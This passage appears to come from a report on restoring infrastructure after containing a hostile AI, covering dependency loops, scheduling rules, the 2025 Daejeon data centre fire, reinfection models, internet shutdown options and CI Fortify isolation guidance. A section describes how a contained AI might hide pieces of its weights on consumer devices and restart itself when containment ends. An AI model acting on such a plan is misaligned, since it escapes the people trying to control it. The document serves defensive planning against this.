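No attacker was involved, so this is evidence about dependencies but only weak evidence about hostile interference. It does show that security measures can create new dependencies. Locks that keep intruders away from a router also delay the engineers who need to repair it, and nobody would want to remove the locks while recovering from a hostile AI. At each site, staff could instead keep keys, paper instructions and a list of people to admit, none of which needs a network.

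### Finding loops and choosing where to break them

Planners can find loops by working through the restoration method on paper before anything has failed. They cross off each function that could start from nothing, then each function that could start once those are running, and so on. Any function left over is either in a loop or depends on one, and tracing its dependencies back will lead to the loop.

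They then need to break each loop by providing a substitute for one of its dependencies. For electricity and communications, the substitute could be a radio network with its own batteries, a power station that can start without the grid, or a written procedure that lets crews act at agreed times without calling anyone. The best choice depends on what is scarce locally. A radio may be cheap to buy, but someone qualified has to check it, and a written procedure needs people who have practised it.

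Choosing the easiest fix for each loop separately may not be the easiest way to fix them all. For example, a region's telephone exchange may need the grid, while the grid needs the exchange, a fuel depot and a waterworks that supplies cooling water. The depot needs the exchange to arrange deliveries, and the waterworks needs it to control distant pumps. These dependencies form three loops, all of which include the exchange's need for the grid.

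| Substitute | Checker-days needed | Loops it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Radios for grid crews | 2 | Grid and exchange |
| Paper delivery schedule at the depot | 1 | Grid, exchange and depot |
| Staff to run the pumps by hand | 5 | Grid, exchange and waterworks |
| Generator, fuel and checked controls at the exchange | 6 | All three |

Breaking the loops separately takes eight checker-days, while the generator breaks them all in six, even though it takes more checker-days than any other item in the table. Planners can compare the combinations by hand on a small map, but probably couldn't on a national one, because computer scientists know of no fast method that always finds the set of breaks requiring the fewest checker-days in a large graph. They would have to settle for a good set, and could sensibly start with functions that appear in many loops.

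### What maps miss and drills find

A dependency map made by asking people what they use every day will leave things out, because staff know what their system needs while it is running but may never have started it from nothing. Maersk, for example, did not need a separate backup of its domain controllers on an ordinary day.

Some links also cross between organisations that don't think of themselves as connected. In July 2021 the Iberian grid separated from the rest of Europe, and some customers lost power. According to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, an expert panel concluded that the cause was a failed communication channel between the emergency services and the grid operator. The panel found no fault in the grid's operation or planning, so a map of the grid alone would not have shown the problem.

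Official plans can also have gaps. In January 2016, US regulators published a review of the power industry's restoration plans that singled out the loss of SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition, the system through which operators see and control remote equipment) as needing further study. The federal energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid followed up the next year (FERC and NERC, 2017). In recovering from a hostile AI, the grid's dependence on SCADA would be one of the first dependencies to check.

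Drills can reveal unrecorded dependencies when people find they can't work without something. Facebook ran exercises called storms, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Janardhan credits them with helping staff bring services back safely that October, when switching everything on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems. But the company had never rehearsed losing the network that joined its data centres, so no drill had shown that the repair tools depended on it.

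A country can't switch off its grid for practice, but a power company could ban staff from using mobile phones for a day and see which jobs stop. Drills should also test backup systems. In Spain, several plants legally required to start on their own could not run stably and joined the grid only after power reached them from elsewhere. The recommendations in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) include some on black-start capability, testing and communication.

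Even a tested substitute may fail when it is needed, so planners should have more than one for each loop. Suppose a recovery has to break five loops, and each substitute works four times in five. With one substitute per loop, the chance of breaking all five is about 33 per cent. With two per loop, it is about 82 per cent. This assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if both substitutes ran the same software.

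## How to rank functions by the harm of delay

A dependency graph usually allows several orders, and to choose between them planners have to compare how much harm each delay would do.

### Harm rates and tolerable outages

Losing a function can do harm at once or only much later. A hospital that loses its patient records gives worse care from the first day, because doctors can't look up allergies or test results. Losing a payroll office's computers does little harm until the end of the month, when wages don't arrive, and the harm then grows as people's savings run out. The harm done each day can also fall, for example as nurses get faster at filling in paper charts.

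Organisations that plan for disruption often reduce all this to one figure for each function, the *maximum tolerable outage*, which is the longest the function can be down before the damage becomes unacceptable. Planners normally aim to restore it well before then. In October 2026, for example, South Korea's interior ministry announced that it would duplicate its 76 most important information systems so that each could return within one hour of a disaster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

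The tolerable outage can depend on the date. A payroll office that pays wages on the 28th can manage without computers for 20 days if it loses them on the 8th, but for only one day if it loses them on the 27th. When the checkers can't meet every limit, which is likely after an attack by a hostile AI, planners also need the harm rates to decide which limit to miss. Two functions may both have a tolerable outage of three days, but losing one may do ten times as much damage on the fourth day as losing the other.

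### Smith's rule

Suppose one team of checkers restores functions one after another. Each function has a harm rate, *w*, and takes *p* days of work. It returns on day *C*, once the team has finished it and everything before it, so its delay causes *w × C* of harm. The aim is to find the order that minimizes the sum of *w × C* over all the functions.

The solution, which W. E. Smith published in 1956, is to divide each function's harm rate *w* by its work *p* and restore the function with the highest ratio first. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) proves the rule by swapping neighbours. Suppose the team restores function *i* and then function *j*. Swapping them doesn't change when any other function returns, because the pair takes the same time in either order. Function *j* returns earlier by *pᵢ*, which reduces the total harm by *wⱼ × pᵢ*, and function *i* returns later by *pⱼ*,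 which adds *wᵢ × pⱼ*. The swap therefore reduces the total whenever *wⱼ/pⱼ* is greater than *wᵢ/pᵢ*. Any order that breaks Smith's rule has at least one such pair of neighbours, so the team can improve it. Repeating the swaps produces the order that the rule recommends, which must be the best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that water has a harm rate of 10 per day and takes two days to restore, hospital records have a harm rate of 9 and take three days, and banking has a harm rate of 12 and takes six. Restoring water first, then hospital records, then banking does the least total harm, 197. Starting with banking because it has the highest harm rate, then restoring water and hospital records, brings the total to 251. From that order, moving water ahead of banking saves 10 × 6 − 12 × 2 = 36, and moving hospital records ahead of banking saves another 18.

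| Order of restoration | Day each returns | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, water, hospital records | 6, 8, 11 | 72 + 80 + 99 = 251 |
| Water, hospital records, banking | 2, 5, 11 | 20 + 45 + 132 = 197 |
| Water, payments core, hospital records, rest of banking | 2, 4, 7, 11 | 20 + 36 + 63 + 33 = 152 |
| Communications core, then the same order | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 0 + 30 + 45 + 72 + 36 = 183 |

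The third row shows the effect of splitting banking in two. Most of the harm from a banking outage comes from people being unable to pay for things. Suppose a payments core has a harm rate of 9 and needs two days' work, while the rest of banking, such as mortgages and statements, has a harm rate of 3 and needs four. The core's ratio is 4.5, which puts it ahead of hospital records, and total harm falls to 152. Splitting this one function reduces total harm by nearly as much as reordering all three did.

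The last row adds a communications core that takes one day to restore and whose absence does no direct harm. It has to go first because none of the other functions can start without it, even though its ratio of zero would put it last under Smith's rule. The other four functions then return a day later, and since their combined harm rate is 31, the total rises from 152 to 183.

Planners should measure work in whichever resource is scarcest. In the region where a shortage of software sets delayed the clinics, they would divide each function's harm rate by the number of software sets it needs. Where only certain specialists can do a job, each group of specialists has its own queue, so a hospital's systems would not be in the queue for grid engineers.

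The textbook also shows that the team gains nothing by interrupting one job for another when every job is available from the start. Governments may be tempted to start every job at once so that nobody feels neglected. If the team in the example split its time equally between water and hospital records, the records would still return on day five, but water would return on day four instead of day two.

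### When functions depend on one another

When some functions depend on others, planners have to compare groups of functions as well as single ones. J. B. Sidney showed how in 1975. For every group that contains everything its members depend on, planners divide the total harm rate by the total work. They restore the group with the highest ratio first, then repeat the calculation with the remaining functions.

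In the example, the communications core and water together have a ratio of 10/3, or about 3.3. Adding the payments core raises it to 19/5, or 3.8, and then adding hospital records lowers it to 3.5. The first group is therefore communications, water and payments, followed by hospital records and the rest of banking. The communications core has no harm rate of its own, but it goes first because the group needs it, so planners don't have to make up a harm rate for it.

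Sidney's method doesn't settle the order inside a group, which is hard to do in general. *Elements of Scheduling* proves that the problem with dependencies is "NP-hard in the strong sense". This means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Any workable order that follows Sidney's groups does at most twice as much harm as the best order. The first group in the example has a total harm rate of 19 and takes five days to restore. In any order, the total harm from this group is at most 19 × 5 = 95, because everything is back by day five. It is also at least half of that, because no smaller group has a better ratio of harm rate to time, so the harm rate can't fall faster than in proportion to the work done. The actual difference between orders is often much smaller. In the example, restoring water before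 payments gives a total harm of 75, and the reverse gives 77.

Planners probably can't get a much better guarantee for every case. *Scheduling to Minimize Total Weighted Completion Time via Time-Indexed Linear Programming Relaxations* (2017) cites a proof by Nikhil Bansal and Subhash Khot that no fast method can guarantee a total below twice the best possible, if a strong version of an unproven conjecture in computer science is true. The paper also gives a method for several identical teams working in parallel, with a total that is never more than about 3.4 times the best possible.

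Sidney's method also assumes that only dependencies can keep work on a function from starting on the first day. If the clean software for a waterworks doesn't arrive until day ten, the method no longer applies. *A (2 + ε)-approximation for precedence constrained single machine scheduling* (2017) divides up the work differently and keeps the total harm from delay to at most slightly more than twice the minimum.

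Many smaller cases are easier to solve than these guarantees imply. The textbook gives a fast method for finding the best order when the graph consists only of chains and separate branches. The method fails when, for example, a hospital needs both the waterworks and the telephone exchange while a bank needs only the exchange. A national graph would almost certainly contain many such patterns, but a town's might not. With ten functions, a computer can try all 3.6 million orders.

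### What models of infrastructure add

Infrastructure is a set of networks, so a repaired substation delivers nothing until a line reaches it, whereas scheduling theory treats a function as either on or off. *Restoration of Services in Interdependent Infrastructure Systems* (Lee, Mitchell and Wallace, 2007) defines five types of interdependency and builds them into a model of flows through connected networks. The model is meant to help managers compare plans for restoring services, and the paper illustrates it with the power, telecommunications and subway systems of lower Manhattan.

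That model was mainly a tool for working out what a given plan would restore. The model in *Restoring infrastructure systems* (Nurre, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, 2012) also schedules the repairs. It assigns crews to tasks to deliver as much service as possible over the whole recovery, giving more weight to important services. This is close to minimising *w × C*. Its quick rule for choosing what to do next picks a set of tasks instead of a single one, for much the same reason that Sidney compared groups.

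Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, tested whether a fixed priority list works when one function supports others. They modelled a city with only part of its normal electricity, where hospitals, banks, a university, waterworks, shops, industry and homes all depend on one data centre to different degrees. They compared two fixed lists, one with the data centre near the bottom and one with it at the top, against a plan that adjusts the data centre's share of electricity to what the others need from it. They scored each plan on how much of the city was working, with 1 meaning all of it.

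| Plan | 40% of normal power | 60% | 80% | Average over all stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre low on a fixed list | 0.166 | 0.273 | 0.734 | 0.449 |
| Data centre top of a fixed list | 0 | 0.502 | 0.726 | 0.433 |
| Share adjusted to dependencies | 0.220 | 0.610 | 0.761 | 0.553 |

When very little power is available, putting the data centre first is disastrous because it leaves no electricity for anyone to use its computing. At 60 per cent power, the list that puts it first does nearly twice as well as the other list. The data centre's rank should therefore depend on how far recovery has got.

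The model supports that point better than it supports the size of the improvement, which is 23 per cent over one list and 28 per cent over the other. The adjusted plan maximises the same score used in the comparison, so it was almost bound to score higher. Zheng and Yang also chose the weights themselves and left out batteries and diesel generators, which would keep a real data centre running for a while.

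### The South Korean data centre fire

South Korea offers a rare chance to compare a government's ranking of its computer systems with the order in which they came back. On 26 September 2025, a battery exploded in a server room at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses many of the government's systems. The fire destroyed 96 of them and disabled the cooling, so the government shut down many more as a precaution. By its count, 647 systems were offline in all. Of these, 436 served the public and 211 served officials, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*.

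The South Korean government grades its systems from 1 to 4 by their impact and number of users. Recovery from the Daejeon fire began with equipment that the public does not use. *Systems coming back online as Daejeon fire recovery process continues* (Han, 2025) reported that by Sunday 28 September engineers had restored cooling in all six computer rooms and had brought back more than half of the network equipment and 763 of 767 security devices. Next they planned to restart 551 systems that the fire had not directly damaged. Systems in the burnt room would take longer.

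The table uses the government's counts as reported, in order of date, in Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*, Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025), The Korea Times (2025), w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) and Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*, which is the source for the last two rows.

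| Date | Systems restored | Grade 1 systems restored |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 91 of 647 (14%) | 20 of 36 |
| 8 October | 167 of 647 (26%) | 22 |
| 12 October | 260 of 709 (37%) | 30 of 40 |
| 23 October | 450 of 709 (63%) | Not given |
| 14 November | 652 of 709 (92%) | Not given |
| 30 December | 709 of 709 | All |

The grades did influence the order. By mid-October the government had restored 77.5 per cent of Grade 1 systems, 51.5 per cent of Grade 2, 45.6 per cent of Grade 3 and 30 per cent of Grade 4. All four figures come only from a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Government Reports 40% of Digital Services Restored After NIRS Data Center Fire*, but Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* gives the same Grade 1 share and a slightly later Grade 2 figure of 54.4 per cent.

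Still, the government restored lower-grade systems before it had finished Grade 1. Between 30 September and 8 October it restored 76 more systems, only two of which were Grade 1. On one of those days, two census websites and a commission's internal mail came back while the Grade 1 count stayed at 22, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire': 25.2% of Paralyzed Administrative Systems Restored*.

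Smith's rule may justify this. The grades measure impact, which is roughly the harm rate, but not the work needed to restore a system. If the remaining Grade 1 systems were in the burnt room and needed weeks of rebuilding, it made sense to restart some easy lower-grade systems first. Officials restarted the second, third and fourth floors early because the fire had affected them less. But the reports don't give the work that each system needed, so we can't tell whether the order was good or whether engineers simply did what was easiest.

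Other departures from the grades fit the theory more clearly. The government restored the postal service and its bank early because the Chuseok holiday was about to raise demand for them, in effect responding to a harm rate that changes with the calendar. Officials also said that restoring a management platform called nTOPS was speeding up the rest of the recovery, according to Particle.news. Like the communications core in the example, such a platform is worth restoring early mainly for the other work it makes possible.

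The government's internal network, Onnara, may have deserved a higher place in the restoration order. It was still down on 29 September, and industry ministry staff had to use paper to book flights and hotels for a delegation negotiating tariffs with the United States, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea*. It was back by 6 October.

The government also began without a complete list of its systems. It raised the number affected from 647 to 709 about two weeks after the fire, and Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reports that it faced criticism for this. Officials first expected a full recovery in two weeks, then in at least four, but it took 95 days.

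Engineers in Daejeon could restart an undamaged system as soon as the cooling and network were ready. After an attack by a hostile AI, engineers would have to check even undamaged systems before restarting them. Those systems would lose much of their speed advantage over damaged ones, so the restoration order would depend more on harm rates.

### When the harm rates are guesses

Nobody has measured the harm rate of losing a country's hospital records for a month, so planners would have to guess. This is a serious weakness, but some wrong guesses would matter little. Smith's rule only compares ratios, so overestimating every harm rate by the same factor does not change the order. Mistakenly swapping two functions with nearly equal ratios also makes little difference to the total harm.

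To test how much an order depends on their guesses, planners can change the guesses and recalculate. In the invented example, they ranked communications first, followed by water, payments, hospital records and the rest of banking. The table shows what happens if they keep that order when one of their harm rates is wrong by a factor of two.

| True harm rate | Cost of the planners' order | Cost of the best order | Extra harm |
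|---|---|---|---|
| As they guessed | 183 | 183 | None |
| Hospital records twice as high | 255 | 240 | 6% |
| Payments core twice as high | 228 | 212 | 8% |
| Payments core half as high | 160.5 | 156 | 3% |
| Water half as high | 168 | 157 | 7% |

The planners' order remains the best one under the other single errors of this size, such as doubling the rate for water. If all four guesses are wrong by a factor of two in the worst combination, the extra harm is 28 per cent. That is about the same as the 27 per cent extra harm in the three-function example from putting the largest harm first and ignoring the work. A rough estimate of the work may therefore help as much as better estimates of harm, and in most places it is easier to make.

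Larger errors in the harm rates can do more damage. If no rate is wrong by more than a factor of *k*, an order that is best for the guesses causes at most *k*² times the least possible harm. That allows four times the harm for a factor of two, far more than in the example, and a hundred times for a factor of ten, which is almost no guarantee. With more functions, planners could have a computer draw thousands of sets of harm rates from the ranges they think plausible and rank the functions for each set. A function that nearly always ranks near the top can stay there. Effort to improve the estimates should go to functions whose position varies widely and that cause a lot of harm when misplaced.

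### Lives and money

Smith's rule needs all harm on one scale, and many people object to putting a price on lives. Planners can sometimes avoid choosing a price by working out the one at which their decision would change. Suppose that hospital records take three days to restore and three people die each day without them, while payments take two days to restore and each day without them costs £40 million. Dividing each daily loss by the days of work needed gives one life for hospital records and £20 million for payments, so the records should go first if a life is worth more than £20 million.

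Government agencies usually use lower figures than that when deciding how much to spend on safety, so the disagreement matters here and someone has to settle it. If the payments failure cost £2 million a day instead, the decision would change at a value of only £1 million per life, and people who disagree widely about that value could still agree to restore the hospital first.

A shop that can't take payments today may make some of the sales next week, so part of its financial loss is only a delay, whereas a death is permanent. But people who can't pay for food or medicine may die, and a figure in pounds would hide those deaths. Some planners might prefer to rank functions by lives alone and use money only to break ties. That avoids putting a price on life, but it would rank even a tiny reduction in expected deaths above any economic loss, and planners would still have to estimate how many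 deaths a payments failure causes. Any such total also ignores who bears the harm, which matters to the question of who should decide.

### When harm rates change

Smith's rule assumes that each harm rate stays constant, and it can fail when a rate changes. Suppose a hospital, a payroll office and an archive each need four days' work to restore. The hospital suffers 5 units of harm a day and the archive 1. The payroll office suffers none until day ten and 20 a day after that. The table shows the total harm each would suffer depending on the day it returns.

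| Function | Back on day 4 | Back on day 8 | Back on day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Payroll office | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Archive | 4 | 8 | 12 |

If planners rank the functions by today's harm rates, payroll goes last and the total harm is 20 + 8 + 40 = 68. If they rank by the rates that will eventually apply, payroll goes first and the total is 0 + 40 + 12 = 52. The best order is hospital, payroll, archive, with a total of 32, because payroll can wait four days without harm but not eight.

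Planners could find this order by choosing one cell from each row and each column with the smallest possible sum. Computers solve this *assignment problem* quickly even for large tables, and the method works whatever pattern harm follows as it rises. It is exact only when the functions need equal amounts of work and don't depend on one another, so real cases would need some rounding.

Planners can also use tolerable outages as deadlines. *Elements of Scheduling* describes the rule of doing the job with the earliest deadline first. If any order can keep every function within its tolerable outage, this one does. Planners don't need harm rates to use the rule, and they can handle dependencies just by making a function's deadline earlier when something more urgent is waiting for it. When no order can meet all the deadlines, the rule still makes the longest overrun as short as possible, but it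 treats a day's overrun as equally bad at an archive and at a hospital.

Whichever method they use, planners would have to revise the order as they learned more. Research on restoring power after disasters is moving in this direction. *Repair Crew Routing for Infrastructure Network Restoration under Incomplete Information* (2025) plans routes for crews who don't yet know all the damage, and *Post-Earthquake Restoration of Electricity-Gas Distribution Systems with Damage Information Collection* (2026) recalculates the plan in stages while keeping the decisions that crews have already carried out. Checkers might similarly find out how much work a site needs only after they arrive.

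Changing plans often could waste a lot of time if checkers kept abandoning half-finished sites. Smith's rule partly prevents this when planners count only the remaining work. A function that needed six days and has three left has twice the ratio it started with, so the team should leave it only for something considerably more urgent. This assumes that half-finished checks stay valid, but the team might have to start a site again if an attacker could get back in while they were away.

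## Restoring services without helping the attacker return

Restoring electricity, networks and data centres after an attack by a hostile AI may increase harm, because they are useful to the AI as well as to the public. If they come back before anyone has removed the AI, it could regain what it lost during containment. Smith's rule does not account for this risk, because it assumes that restoring a function can only reduce harm.

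### What the AI gains from each service

Gruetzemacher thinks some of the five things that containment targets would be enough on their own to keep an AI running in one region. A capable AI would also run across many computers, so no one could stop it by unplugging a single machine, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Authorities therefore can't restore power or networks to everyone except the AI, and have to judge each service partly by how much restoring it would help the AI. The table rates some common services this way. The ratings are inferred from Gruetzemacher's list, and he does not rank services himself.

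| Service | What the AI gains if it returns | When it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, clinics and heating that staff run on site | Almost nothing | Once staff have checked the equipment |
| Electricity for homes and essential sites | Power for copies stored there, which still can't reach one another | Early, while networks stay off |
| Voice radio and basic telephone calls | A way to impersonate people and give false orders | Early, if callers can prove who they are |
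| Payments and other services that link many sites | Routes between sites, and possibly money | Once they run on a few dedicated links |
| Mobile data and broadband | The means to spread and coordinate | After neutralisation, or in small separate areas |
| Large data centres and automated factories | Computing power and the ability to make things | Last |

Planners can account for this danger by subtracting the expected damage from a breakout from a service's harm rate. Suppose that each day without broadband does 8 units of harm, and that restoring it adds a 0.1 per cent chance each day that the AI breaks out and does 10,000 units. The expected damage is 10 units a day, more than the 8 that restoring broadband would prevent, so it should stay off however little work it needs. A waterworks that would prevent 5 units a day and adds almost no risk should come back first. If neutralisation later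 halves the chance of a breakout, broadband becomes worth restoring. These numbers are invented, and the broadband decision reverses if the daily chance is below 0.08 per cent. Nobody could estimate the chance precisely enough to tell 0.08 from 0.1. The waterworks decision is easier because only a much larger error would reverse it.

Some services can return in part. A hospital could run its patient records on a network inside the building and leave the link to other hospitals off.

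### Neutralising the AI before relaxing containment

Containment stops a hostile AI from acting but may leave it intact. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting the authorities' restrictions before neutralising the AI "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions", and that the threat could then return at nearly its original strength.

He describes how an AI might prepare for this. Before containment, it splits its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into pieces and hides them on many consumer devices. It also writes a small program that holds the passwords to those devices and monitors the news. When reports show that containment is ending, the program restarts the AI across the devices. The AI would run slowly, but it would have learned from its failed attempt. The plan needs many passwords and a working network, so it can't succeed while the devices stay disconnected.

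Relaxing containment early might not undo all of the defenders' progress, because during containment they could fix the flaws that the AI had used, replace stolen passwords and destroy some of its copies. But the public might be less willing to accept a second shutdown, which would leave defenders worse off than before. How much they lose by relaxing containment early therefore depends on how much they repair first.

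It is also hard to know when the AI has been fully neutralised. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay hidden, which would tempt people to switch everything back on. He suggests first restarting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnostics, and that AI data centres may need safe modes designed for this purpose.

Defenders might neutralise the hostile AI faster with a "hunter/killer" AI that searches machines for it and deletes it. Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, doubts that such a tool could be strong enough to win and still stay under human control. The tool's advantage would be computing power, since defenders could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to scavenge for machines. To run it, defenders might need to restart a few data centres early, despite the danger, and connect them only to the machines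 being searched.

Gruetzemacher says that recovery can begin once the AI is contained and before it is neutralised, though neutralising it would make recovery much easier. Restoration could start with the intermediate state he mentions, in which power returns while networks and consumer devices stay disconnected. Refrigerators, heating and hospital equipment would work again, but pieces of an AI scattered over many devices could not connect with one another.

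This state is less secure than it sounds. A single large computer could store and run a complete copy of the AI without a network, so data centres would have to stay off or under guard. Satellite links and memory sticks could connect sites that authorities believed were separate. Grid engineers also need some data links, so a few dedicated networks would be running.

Authorities could make the disconnection permanent and replace the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks this would give almost complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. It would also take a long time, judging by the years American carriers have needed to replace equipment from just two manufacturers.

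### The limits and cost of an internet shutdown

Keeping networks off also does harm, which grows the longer it takes to neutralise the AI. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) cites a 2024 outage, involving the security company CrowdStrike, that disabled 8.5 million computers and led to the cancellation of 2,200 flights in the United States. The article treats that outage as small compared with a nationwide shutdown.

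People might suffer this harm and still not achieve full containment. Vermeer examined three ways the United States might shut down the global internet at short notice and without lengthy negotiations.

| Method | What it requires | How the AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the largest backbone networks withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Control of nearly all these networks at once, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up new routes through smaller networks |
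| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect the exchange points and undersea cables that join networks | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Use private cables, satellites and links within countries |

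Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the easiest target. Even if it were disabled, most name lookups would keep working for up to a day because other servers keep copies of the records. Physical disconnection could never be complete, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic.

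All three methods would slow or contain the AI but not eradicate it, and people would have to organise the eradication without the internet. Losing domain names might hurt defenders more than the AI, because the names exist for people's convenience.

Vermeer's analysis of a global internet shutdown is preliminary and rests on reasoning about how the internet works, since nobody has tried one. He left out narrower measures, such as dividing a network into segments or cutting power to particular data centres. He suggests that countries that had planned together could use local and national measures instead of a global shutdown. Isolating a single country can be much easier. Schneier on Security gives the example of a country with one mobile operator or only two fibre cables to the rest of the world. But copies of the AI already inside that country could still communicate with one another.

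If a shutdown would probably be incomplete, checkers would have to clean machines while the AI could still reach some of them.

### Why isolation can matter more than cleaning speed

The imaginary city's fifty checkers clear 200 machines a day, so they would finish all 40,000 in 200 days if every machine stayed clean. If the AI instead retakes 2 per cent of the clean machines each day, it retakes few at first. But at 10,000 clean machines it would retake 200 a day, as many as the checkers clear, so the number of clean machines would stop rising.

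More generally, if checkers clean *c* machines a day and the AI retakes a fraction *r* of the clean ones each day, the number of clean machines *N* changes by *c − rN* a day. Starting from zero, *N* can never exceed *c/r*. With *c* = 200 and *r* = 0.02, the limit is 10,000. Reaching 50,000 at the same cleaning speed would require an *r* of 0.004 or less. After *t* days, *N* is approximately (*c/r*)(1 − e^(−*rt*)). The figures in the table come from this formula and are illustrations, not forecasts.

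| Cleaned per day | Daily rate of recompromise | Ceiling | Clean after 100 days | Days to clean all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | None | 20,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 8,600 | Never |
| 400 | 0.02 | 20,000 | 17,300 | Never |
| 200 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 12,600 | Never |
| 200 | 0.004 | 50,000 | 16,500 | 402 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 200,000 | 19,000 | 223 |

Doubling the number of checkers raises the ceiling as much as halving *r* does, and it produces more clean machines in the first 100 days, but neither is enough to get all 40,000 machines clean. Cutting *r* from 0.02 to 0.004 is enough, and disconnecting machines from shared networks might achieve that quickly. Raising the ceiling as far by cleaning alone would take 250 checkers instead of 50, and that many may not exist. Isolation can therefore matter more than cleaning speed. Even at 0.004, the AI would retake 160 machines a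 day once all 40,000 were clean, so the checkers would spend four-fifths of their time cleaning machines again.

The model assumes that both rates are constant, that every machine is equally exposed, and that checkers know at once which machines the AI has retaken. If they don't, they will keep relying on compromised machines, which is worse than having too few machines.

A constant *r* suits an AI that attacks from outside the city, for example from a data centre abroad. If the AI could spread only from infected machines inside the city, *r* would fall as the checkers cleaned them. Suppose *r* is a constant *b* times the share of machines still infected. The AI then retakes the most machines per day when half of them are clean, so the city can finish only if *c* is more than a quarter of *b* times the total number of machines. With 200 cleaned a day and 40,000 machines in total, *b* must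 be below 0.02. At 0.025 the city gets stuck at about 11,000 clean machines. If it borrowed enough checkers to get past 29,000, its own fifty could finish the job after the borrowed ones left.

A machine stays clean for 1/*r* days on average, which is 50 days at 0.02 and 1,000 days at 0.001. A day of checking therefore keeps machines clean for much longer on an isolated network than on a connected one, which is another reason to start with local services.

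The value of *r* in practice is very uncertain, and past attacks suggest values thousands of times apart. The attackers who exploited Barracuda's email appliances compromised about 5 per cent of them in roughly seven months. At a steady pace that is about 0.00024 of the remaining appliances a day, but these attackers were picking targets quietly and could probably have gone faster. At the other extreme, NotPetya disabled almost all of Maersk's computers at once in 2017, and the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. None of these attacks involved an AI.

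In July 2026, AI agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers within days, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many servers they could reach. According to *AI Attacks on OT*, a blog post by Patrick Miller for the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA thinks attacks by AI agents are faster and larger than earlier ones but use the same tactics. Miller argues that operators who can't fix flaws in their control systems within three days should focus on reducing their exposure to the internet. A consultancy has an interest in alarming its clients, but the reinfection model supports the same advice.

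Old figures are a poor guide, so the city should measure *r* itself. Checkers could re-examine 100 machines ten days after cleaning them, which would take half a day. If the AI had retaken 18 of them, *r* would be about 0.02, and if it had retaken 4, about 0.004. A sample this small could easily mislead, and the AI might also hide from the second check. Attackers may also change their pace. In RADICS, a series of US exercises in restarting a grid under cyberattack, the attackers struck again during the recovery.

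### CI Fortify

Several governments have told operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to work in isolation, in guidance called CI Fortify. Australia published its guidance in October 2025, and the United States followed in May 2026. In July 2026 the two countries' cybersecurity agencies, the FBI and international partners issued joint advice on how to isolate systems.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) defines critical services as those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. It defines vital systems as the operational technology and supporting systems essential to keeping a critical service running. Operators therefore start with the service and work back to the computers it needs. The centre tells them to keep an inventory of their equipment and its dependencies, identify the vital systems, and choose the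 points where they could disconnect them.

Operators should then develop the ability to isolate their vital systems from the internet, their own corporate networks and other companies for three months while continuing to deliver critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely. The centre says they might have to rebuild if malicious code acts before or after isolation, if isolation is incomplete, if they doubt that they have removed the attacker, or if they no longer trust their ordinary backups. All of these would be likely after an attack by a hostile AI.

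To be able to rebuild, operators should keep tested, offline copies of firmware, settings and procedures, and store spare equipment within quick reach. They decide what to prioritise by working out the least they need to rebuild a critical function. The resulting *minimum operating state* may be very different from normal operation and may rely on manual work. Isolating systems also creates manual work, because automated processes that depend on the severed connections will stop.

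The American version makes harsher assumptions. According to POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, CISA tells operators to assume that attackers already have some access to their operational technology and that no outside help will be available. It asks them to be able to operate safely in isolation for "weeks to months", while Australia specifies three months. Operators should set a target for how much service to deliver, based on the needs of priority customers such as military sites and essential public services.

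For CISA, recovery includes practising how to replace systems or switch to manual operation if isolation fails, according to TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative*. CISA also warns that restoring a system may require a licensing server or a connection to a business network. It wants equipment makers to remove such barriers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. None of this is binding, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to count in later regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits, according to *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026).

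The joint advice, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2026), sets out six steps:

1. Identify the minimum set of systems that the critical service needs.
2. Identify critical customers and set a target for them, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day.
3. Group networks and machines by how critical they are and how far operators trust them.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access and cloud services.
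5. Build points where operators can separate and isolate those systems.
6. Write an isolation plan that works in stages, and test it.

In one example, an imaginary electricity company isolates its systems in stages. It first ends remote access by people working from home, then from its own offices. Next it cuts the links between its operational technology and everything else, then its less important links to other companies' operational technology, and finally isolates its vital systems completely.

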